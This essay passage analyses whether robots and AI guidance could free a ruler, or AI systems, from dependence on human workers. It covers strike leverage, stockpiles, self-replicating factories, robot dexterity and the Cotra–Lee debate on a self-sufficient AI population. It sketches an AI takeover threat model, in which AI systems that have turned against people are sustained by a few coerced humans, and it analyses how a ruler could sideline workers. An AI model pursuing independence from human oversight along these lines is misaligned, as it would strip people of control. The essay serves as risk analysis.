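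Cotra and Lee were partly counting different things, since Cotra meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots. Lee still disagrees, because the jobs robots cannot finish are scattered. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a fibre-optic cable, or move through a crawl space to connect one. A mine in Chile that supplies something essential needs somebody there even if robots do 99% of the work. Lee later says he is unsure whether the total is millions or hundreds of millions.

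Lee's argument about distance is more convincing than his number. Suppose an economy has 20,000 mines, substations, factories and cable routes that each need one person on call at all times. Those posts would need about 97,000 people, however little work they did, and a thousand people could cover only about 200 sites. But a police force that buys its copper and chips from other countries has far fewer sites to staff, so Cotra's number is more plausible for an army or police force than for a whole civilisation.

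Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to track this number as it falls because, once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could sustain AI systems that had turned against everyone else. A group that small could also sustain a ruler's automated army or police.

### Trials with beginners

Several trials have measured how well AI guidance works for manual tasks. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) had 12 students prepare tea, sandwiches and a dessert and apply a tourniquet, with an AI headset, with written instructions or with neither. In *TanCRAFT*, Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) had people assemble tangram puzzles under a camera. Their software predicts where a person is about to put a piece and sounds a warning if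 the piece doesn't belong there.

In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions*, Frederiksen (2026) tested an animated robot face that talks people through a repair. People tell the robot the colour of a sticker, connect four of ten wires accordingly and check that a lamp comes on.

The trial closest to skilled industrial work took place in a Harvard cleanroom. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave novices goggles that tracked their progress and corrected their mistakes as they etched, coated and patterned silicon wafers.

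| Task | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking and first aid | 20% succeeded first time, or 29% with written instructions | 70% succeeded first time |
| Tangram puzzle | 4.9 mistakes on average | 0.9 mistakes on average |
| Rewiring a box | Not tested | 19 of 20 people succeeded |
| Cleanroom work on wafers | Novices with a manual often failed | Novices matched experienced users |

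The cleanroom result is the most impressive, because novices normally need months or years of mentoring to learn this work. But the goggles drew on recordings of experts doing the same steps, and the novices followed known procedures. Chip companies need experienced engineers most when yield falls even though everyone has followed the procedure.

*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which repair technicians also relied on improvisation, experience and tips from colleagues more than on manuals. None of the four trials asked a beginner to find an unknown fault in an old machine.

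Guidance made much less difference in a large trial at a real workplace. *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with nearly 6,000 shoppers for Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. AI directions to products raised productivity by 3.16%. Less experienced shoppers relied on the directions more but did not consistently do better. Most adults can already find groceries, so the result is weak evidence about jobs that beginners cannot do at all.

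Some employers already combine guidance with close monitoring. At an engine plant in southern China, cameras check every manual post for missing, wrong or reversed parts and record the worker's movements (Xie, 2026, *Factories Reshaped by AI*). *Southern Grid Institute Completes Industrial AI Work Glasses* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes prototype glasses for electricity meter installers. The glasses diagnose faults, give spoken warnings and stamp the video with the time and place. A ruler could use such records to train substitutes and to catch careless or disloyal workers.

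### Guided substitutes in a strike

AI guidance shortens R, the time a ruler needs to restore supply with other people. In the earlier refinery example, the strikers could hold out for 60 days and the country had petrol for 20, so drivers went without for 40 days. If guidance cut the training of substitutes from 90 days to 25, the substitutes would restart the refinery before the strikers gave in, and the shortage would last only five days. The refinery would employ as many people as before, but they would have much less leverage. They might lose pay too, since Davidson and Hadshar think that wages could become more equal as AI direction made workers easier to replace.

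AI guidance would also make forced labour more useful. Forced labour is best suited to simple work that is easy to check, and an AI can turn a skilled job into such work by dividing it into small steps and monitoring each one.

The ruler would still need experts to record their work, and to record it again whenever the equipment changed. Skilled workers therefore have the most leverage before they are filmed, because afterwards their employer has the recordings. A union that understood this might refuse to let its members be filmed, or allow it only in return for a lasting guarantee of jobs.

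The ruler would also depend on whoever runs the AI. Lin and colleagues used models that run in the cloud. If the ruler's system did the same, a strike by data centre engineers or a foreign company cutting off his access could leave the substitutes without instructions just when he needed them. Running the models on the headsets would remove this weakness, but the smaller models that fit there might give worse advice.

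### How long a stockpile lasts

Spare machines and parts give the ruler more time to replace workers, but do not make the workers easier to replace. The number of months a stockpile lasts is the number of spares divided by the number lost each month.

The table applies this to the police force and army described earlier, each with 10,000 drones in service. A drone lasts four years with the police and a week with the army.

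| | Police | Army at war |
|---|---|---|
| Drones lost each month | 208 | 43,000 |
| Endurance with 5,000 spares | 2 years | 3.5 days |
| Spares needed for two years | 5,000 | 1.04 million |
| Work to build them, at 200 hours each | 560 person-years | 116,000 person-years |

A stockpile lasts only until its scarcest part runs out. If each police drone needs two new batteries a year, the force uses 1,667 a month, and 5,000 spare batteries last three months. After that, most of the spare drones would be useful only for their batteries.

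Parts also deteriorate in storage. Suppose a stock would last n months if nothing deteriorated, but a fraction d of what remains becomes unusable each month. The stock then lasts about this many months:

ln(1 + dn)/d

If 1% of the stored parts spoil each month, a two-year stock lasts 21 or 22 months, but a ten-year stock lasts only about six and a half years. The ruler could avoid this by regularly replacing the oldest parts, but would then need the factories again.

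The people who build a stockpile have leverage until they finish. Workers who see it growing have a reason to strike early, so a ruler has a reason to hide how much he has stored. Afterwards he still depends on a few storekeepers and guards, and on mechanics to fit the parts. A single fire could destroy years' worth of spares. In a war, stored drones may become obsolete before anyone flies them, so a large stockpile would help an army less than the table suggests.

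### Mechanics from abroad

The Afghan air force is an example of how quickly a force can lose its hired mechanics. The United States had supplied it with Black Hawk helicopters and other aircraft that Afghans could not yet maintain alone, and contractors did nearly all the maintenance on some types. In January 2021 American advisers warned that without contractors, none of the aircraft types would stay effective for more than a few months.

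The contractors left that spring and summer along with American troops. SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, reported that 77% of the Black Hawks were ready to fly in April and May, but only 39% in June. Crews were flying every type of aircraft at least 25% beyond its recommended maintenance interval. Some contractors tried to advise Afghan mechanics by video call from abroad, but this could not replace the people who had left.

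Kabul fell on 15 August. The loss of maintenance was only one cause. The Taliban were also assassinating pilots, American air support had shrunk, and many army units surrendered with little fighting. But helicopters had carried food, ammunition and reinforcements to isolated posts, so each helicopter that was grounded made surrender more likely.

Iran coped better than Afghanistan when American technicians left during the 1979 revolution. The shah had bought 79 F-14 fighters, and Washington stopped supplying parts for them. Iranian technicians kept some flying throughout the eight-year war with Iraq by stripping grounded aircraft, making some parts themselves and using smuggled ones. Iran already had many trained technicians when the Americans left, while Afghanistan had only a few months to learn to manage without contractors it had relied on for years.

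Foreign mechanics are useful to a ruler because they have no relatives in the crowd and little reason to join a local strike. But they can go home, and are most likely to when the country becomes dangerous, which is when he most needs them. Their government can also order them out, even if they want to stay. Hiring them, like buying foreign chips, gives another state leverage over him that his own people would otherwise have. A second supplier would reduce the risk, but he would have to buy two kinds of machine and keep two sets of parts.

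### Paying a few people very well

If only a few workers are hard to replace, the ruler can afford to make them rich. Suppose 500 technicians could stop the machines within a week. Paying each an extra $100,000 a year would cost $50 million a year, compared with $5 billion for 50,000 workers. A technician who expected ten years of this extra pay would have $1 million to lose by joining a strike.

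The Soviet Union housed its nuclear weapons workers in closed cities, which outsiders needed permission to enter, and gave them better food and homes than most citizens had. The system worked for decades but depended on state money. In the 1990s Russia fell months behind on their wages. Vladimir Nechai, who directed one of the two main weapons laboratories, killed himself in October 1996, reportedly in despair at being unable to pay his staff. Some workers protested, but most stayed at their posts, perhaps out of loyalty to the work or because there were few other jobs in a closed city.

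Paying specialists highly makes a ruler depend on a steady income, although a small workforce might tolerate a few missed payments. It also encourages the specialists to ask for more. If ten engineers can switch off the entire police force, they can demand far more than engineers earn in other jobs. A second team that can do the same work weakens the first team's position, unless the two teams bargain together.

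Such a small group is also easier for the ruler's enemies to win over. A general planning a coup, or a foreign intelligence service, would need only a few of the ten and could offer them more than the ruler pays.

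## Whether general-purpose robots could replace the remaining workers

If robots replaced the last ten engineers, a ruler's enemies would have no engineers left to bribe. But those robots would also have to build and repair other robots, as well as the power stations and factories that supply them. Engineers worked on this problem decades before such robots were possible because they wanted to put factories on the Moon.

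### Machines that copy themselves

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes how it would copy itself. The machine reads a tape to find out which part to look for. It picks up a part, tests it, throws it back if it is the wrong one and tries again. It joins the right parts together until it has built a second machine with a blank tape. Finally it copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on.

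Von Neumann's tape has to describe only the machine, because the machine can copy the tape without interpreting it. This avoids the old objection that a machine containing a full description of itself would also need a description of that description, and so on forever.

A machine can easily copy itself if someone else has done nearly all the work, including making the complicated parts. Freitas and Gilbreath give an extreme example, in which a robot "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished. Closure measures how much of the work the system does itself.

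NASA's 1980 summer study, which Freitas and Gilbreath edited, applied this idea to a factory on the Moon. Rockets would land a 100-ton "seed". Its robots would strip-mine the soil and melt some of it into paving slabs, while its chemical plants extracted metals and other materials to make parts. A roof of solar cells would supply the power. Freitas and Zachary (1981) assume that the seed could make its own weight in new equipment every year. They calculate that if all the machines helped build each new unit, the factory could produce over four billion tons a year after 18 years, about as much as all human industry did at the time.

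To reach full closure, a factory must be able to make every kind of part it contains, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. Each machine engineers add to make a missing part contains parts of its own, some of which may also be missing. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires r new kinds on average. If r is less than 1, the full list has 1,000/(1 − r) kinds, which is 2,000 when r is 0.5 and 10,000 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends.

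Human industry as a whole must already be able to make all its own parts, since its factories produced the machines in other factories. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit as coming close to this for cars. The complex made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines, but it also employed about 100,000 people at its peak. A system can therefore make nearly all its own parts and still depend completely on its workers.

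### Why the last few per cent matter

Early studies of space factories concluded that such factories could make 90% to 96% of what they needed by weight. Engineers call the rest "vitamin parts", because a body needs only small amounts of vitamins but cannot make them all. A lunar factory that made 96% of what it needed would import one twenty-fifth as much material as one that imported everything. Microchips are usually the first choice for import, because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment.

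In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues agree that nearly full closure is far easier than full closure. But a growing industry needs more imports every year. If 100 tons of new equipment includes 4 tons of imports, and production doubles every year, the factory needs about 4,000 tons of imports ten years later. Metzger and colleagues expect that within a few decades even tiny chips would cost too much to launch. In their plan, the lunar industry begins with crude machines and imported electronics, then builds its own lithography machines and finally makes its own chips.

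Closure by weight can also be misleading. If the makers of a 50-kilogram robot have to import 50 grams of chips for it, they have 99.9% closure but cannot finish a single robot without those chips. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) makes this point about space settlements, where a surplus of steel cannot make up for missing motors, electronics or measuring instruments. Similarly, if robots do 99% of the labour hours in a power station but cannot repair the cooling pumps, the station still depends on whoever can.

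### What work would be left

Damon Binder has estimated what kinds of labour a self-reproducing industrial economy would need. He starts with the US input-output tables and replaces every industry's workers with robots and chips. An economy devoted to making more of itself consists mostly of construction, machinery, metals and other heavy industry, with hardly any restaurants or schools. He then lists the occupations it would need and divides them into tasks using O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves. He weights each task by the number of people who do it and judges what a machine would need to take it over.

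| Kind of work | Share of labour | What would replace people |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, planning and tasks that would disappear | About 53% | Software, or nothing |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors and an AI at the controls |
| Inspecting and reading instruments | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones that carry them |
| Manual work in factories | About 16% | Robot arms and mobile robots |
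| Manual work outdoors | About 11% | Rugged construction and mining robots |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% | Robots that can reach and handle what people can |

The last three rows make up the 33% of labour that takes movement and dexterity. Binder assumes that an AI able to do any remote job could also learn to control a robot, since people already perform surgery and handle radioactive material by remote control. If he is right, robot bodies would be needed for only a third of the work.

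Binder considers factory work the easiest of the three, because engineers can design the building around the robots. Repairs are harder because every breakdown is different and the broken part may be hard to reach. He guesses that if people had to automate everything today, they would fail at a few per cent of the work. One example is routing a whole bundle of wires through a machine, which no existing machine can do, although machines can cut, strip and join the wires. Another is work that a person does by touch, such as plugging in a connector behind a metal flange or tightening a screw inside a cabinet.

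Engineers could avoid some of these tasks by designing equipment for robots, with modules that slide into place and connect themselves. Older equipment is harder for robots to repair because its builders assumed that people would do it. A rapidly growing economy might scrap such equipment, but a ruler who has just seized power depends on the substations and water mains he inherits.

Binder's shares also suit a growing economy better than a police force. The economy in his estimate spends most of its labour on building things, whereas a police force facing an unarmed population mainly needs upkeep. In the earlier example of 100,000 drones with two-year lifespans, upkeep takes 2,000 of the 7,600 workers, or 26%. Software could do some of that work, such as scheduling and diagnosis, but the hardest tasks to automate would probably still make up a much larger share of the work than Binder estimates.

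### Whether robots need a sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that current training methods will not give humanoid robots skilled hands, despite the hundreds of millions of dollars or more that investors are spending on training. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which help people notice when an object starts to slip or a screw catches its thread. Most robots learn from video and from recordings of people operating robots remotely, which contain little or no information about touch.

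Binder replies that crude hands can do a great deal under intelligent control. Some people farm and weld with a split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. Others with permanently numb hands learn to guide them by sight. A robot also does not need fingers to hold a drill, since its makers can bolt the drill to its arm.

Recent progress partly supports Binder. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of household tasks that he thought were beyond existing robots. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. But people with numb hands succeed because they can see what they are doing, so their example does not show that a robot could handle a connector hidden from view. Binder accepts that such work may take longest to automate. He and Brooks therefore disagree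 mainly about how much work needs touch, and much of the work that needs it is repair.

Brooks predicted in September 2025, as quoted in Scientific American, that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. In March that year, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had said the problem would take a few years. A full-size walking robot might also fall on people, so Brooks advised staying at least three metres away.

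### How long a robot has to last

Timothy B. Lee also doubts that robot hands are good enough, but in his debate with Cotra he gives durability as much weight. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, he argues, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. He notes that nobody knows how to build an aircraft that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird, although aircraft outperform birds in some other ways. The human body might be similarly hard to match with steel and plastic.

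By Binder's figures, whether a robot is a good investment depends heavily on how long it lasts and how much repairs cost. He calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour. A robot that wore out after one week would have done only about $5,000 worth of work. If it could be repaired for $1,000 each week, it would still be a good investment, earning about $4,000 a week after repairs, but it would lose money if each repair cost $6,000.

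A ruler might accept the loss, but he would still need someone to make the repairs. Suppose each robot needs 20 hours of skilled repair after every 168-hour week of work. If other robots can do the repairs, about 12% of the robot workforce is busy repairing the rest, which is tolerable. If only people can, 1,000 robots need 20,000 hours of human work a week, or nearly 580 mechanics working 1,800 hours a year each. If each robot failed only once a year, about 11 mechanics would be enough.

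Lee also thinks most employers will prefer simpler machines. A fixed arm is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid and might do 90% of a job, as long as a person brings it the parts. Under this arrangement, productivity can rise for decades while factories still need some workers.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Nobody has a reliable count of how many humanoid robots companies are making. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three figures for the first half of the year. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, and Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites another Chinese industry body, which estimates that China shipped more than 40,000, or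 97% of the world total.

The counts may differ partly because they use different definitions of a humanoid, some of which may include robots on wheels. Forecasts have also risen quickly. Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of China's full-year 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

Shipment figures measure how many robots companies can build, not how much work the robots do. Tao and Zhang's source says the industry has moved past small trials into routine use. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), published a month earlier, describes robots entering factories one workstation and one repetitive task at a time. Xinhua's account is more convincing because it describes particular factories and quotes a manufacturer on what its robots cannot do.

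That manufacturer, Aitu, is testing robots that separate pieces of fabric and lay them out for sewing. They succeed 97% of the time with one product and one type of fabric. The company estimates that a robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. If the estimate proves right, Brooks's forecast was too pessimistic, at least for simple handling. But at a 97% success rate, a robot that handled one piece every ten seconds would fail about 11 times an hour, so someone would have to stay nearby. Aitu's general manager says the robots can do single steps well but cannot run a whole production flow without people.

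Another robot, the G2, completed 2,283 tasks without a mistake in eight hours at an electronics factory, according to its maker. That result is encouraging but still statistically compatible with an error rate of about one in 760. The G2 also cut the time to thread a hole in a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9.

Industry executives quoted in *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) say that humanoid robots struggle when a task departs from their programmed routine. Carmakers are bringing humanoids into their plants, but The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports that experts doubt they will deliver the promised efficiency gains.

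The most popular demonstrations are weak evidence of whether robots could do this work. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, describes how robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed synchronised martial arts at China's Spring Festival Gala in February 2026. Lee points out that dancing is fairly easy for robots, while picking up an object without crushing it is hard.

### Factories without people

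For decades, manufacturers have been trying to run factories without workers. In 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots. Freitas and Zachary call it the first "unmanned" factory in the machinery industry, but it was to have 100 supervisory staff. In the 1970s, a Japanese government study proposed a plant with a crew of ten instead of about 750 workers.

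Some plants now run with nobody inside. This works because they make predictable products from parts that arrive in a standard form, on machines that engineers set up in advance. People still install and repair the machines, and make many of the parts elsewhere. FANUC, which runs such plants, employs thousands of people. Modern chip factories have hardly anyone on the production floor but hundreds of engineers and technicians nearby.

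Binder makes the same distinction. He thinks AI able to do all remote work would make it fairly simple to build factories that need no workers for routine operation, but he treats installation and repair as a separate, harder problem. There is also little evidence yet about robots building robots on a large scale. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models the growth of the robot population and separates production that people organise from production by the robots themselves. It describes the strength of the robots' own effect as "presently unmeasured".

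### How fast an automated economy could grow

If robots could do all the work, including making robots, economic growth would no longer depend on the number of people. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate. The calculation assumes that the economy reinvests everything it produces and that all its industries grow together, so none runs short of what it needs from the others.

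In a hypothetical economy, a machine can make either 1.6 new machines or 0.8 tons of metal a year, and each new machine takes half a ton of metal. The economy grows fastest when half its machines make metal and the other half make machines. Every 100 machines then produce 80 new ones a year. If ten wear out each year, the net growth rate is 0.7 a year, and the number of machines doubles in ln 2/0.7, or about one year.

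Binder does the same calculation with around 400 real industries. The growth rate depends heavily on how many hours a day the factories run.

| | Factories run for today's hours | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run growth rate | 0.56 a year | 0.79 a year |
| Long-run doubling time | About 15 months | Between 10 and 11 months |
| First doubling of energy output | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
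| Second doubling of energy output | 1.9 more years | 1.4 more years |

The first doubling is slow because today's economy has the wrong mix of industries. Suppose only ten of every 100 machines in the invented economy can make metal at first. They make 8 tons a year, enough for 16 new machines, while ten old ones wear out. This economy has to concentrate on metal before it can grow quickly. The real economy similarly has plenty of shops and houses but few robots and too few machine tools to make them.

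Binder also uses a simpler model of the transition. Investors put a share s of today's yearly output into a new automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If it takes v units of capital to produce one unit of output a year, the new sector matches the whole of today's economy after this many years:

t = ln(1 + gv/s)/g

With rough values of 0.6 for g and 3 for v, investing 13% of output, about the share the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, gives 4.5 years. Investing only 0.1% gives 12.5 years. A government that tried to stop the process by limiting investment would therefore only delay it by several years, unless it blocked nearly all investment.

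Construction delays also slow growth, but Binder finds that the economy would still double in well under two years once it had the right mix of industries. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take about 20 months. A commenter objected that production cannot grow faster than demand for goods, and asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that the people who control the machines might want weapons instead, and that an arms race has no natural limit. A ruler who feared his neighbours could easily create that demand for weapons.

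The calculation assumes that robots can already replace every worker, so it cannot show when they will.

### One task in twenty

Binder argues that displaced workers could take on any leftover task. Suppose 100 people make 100 units of something, and machines take over 19 of 20 equal tasks. Five people can now do the remaining task for all 100 units. If the other 95 learn it too, all 100 people could support 2,000 units. If output doubles every year, it takes about 4.3 years to grow twentyfold, and Binder expects that engineers will probably have automated the last task by then.

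Leftover tasks need not prevent growth, then, but the five people could still halt production by striking. The ruler would need to replace them before stocks ran out, and Binder's argument suggests that the 95 displaced workers would be a large pool of potential strike-breakers.

How useful the 95 are as replacements depends on how long the task takes to learn. If the task is carrying boxes to a robot, the ruler can replace the five the same day. If it is finding faults in high-voltage equipment and takes three years to learn, the 95 cannot be trained in time to end a two-month strike. Having an AI direct the replacements might shorten the training, provided the AI can diagnose the fault.

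As output grows, idle people move into the last task, and by the time output has grown twentyfold, all 100 people are doing it. A ruler in an arms race would therefore come to depend on more workers and have fewer people to replace them with. A ruler who wanted only a police force of fixed size could keep output at its starting level, with five workers and 95 possible replacements. Full automation would matter less to him, because partial automation would already have weakened all but the most skilled workers.

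### When AI might need no people at all

In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, published her proposal for a milestone that amounts to full closure for AI. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died, using robots to run the mines, power stations and chip factories it depends on. She thinks AI might reach this milestone within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of reaching it within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

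Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their intelligence, which is improving quickly, and that AI companies and chipmakers would hurry to use capable robots. Lee accepts that AI might be clever enough within ten years. But he has watched delivery robots and driverless cars spread more slowly than he expected, and he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to a hundred million or more cheap, durable robots.

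Cotra also considers a route that does not depend on ordinary robots, in which very advanced AI might design tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves. Lee thinks a new technology of that kind could take decades to develop. No such machine exists, and people's estimates of its likelihood depend mostly on how much they expect intelligence alone to achieve.

Cotra and Lee each name evidence that would change their mind over the next two or three years. Cotra would expect AI to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated or if robots did not take over more of the work of making chips and electricity. She also wants figures on how fast robot hands are improving. Lee would move towards her view if humanoids quickly became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair. Even mediocre ones would count, because people could redesign machines to suit them, for instance with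 bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential.

The shipments of 2026 are the kind of evidence Lee asked for. If companies ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double that number every year, they will have built 100 million by the end of 2036. If shipments quadruple every year, as Counterpoint's figures suggest they just did, they will pass that total in 2032. Neither projection subtracts robots that wear out, and there is still little public evidence on how often humanoids break down or what it costs to repair them. The growth in shipments therefore supports Cotra's view, but Lee's main objection is still unresolved.

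A ruler might be able to do without his own workers years before the world reaches Cotra's milestone, because he can import chips and does not need an industry that can grow forever. But the milestone covers the world's industry as a whole, so even after it was reached, a country without chip factories would still depend on whoever owned them.

Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last few workers are. A ruler could test this by sending the technicians home for a month, but in that time some machines might fail in ways that only those technicians could repair.
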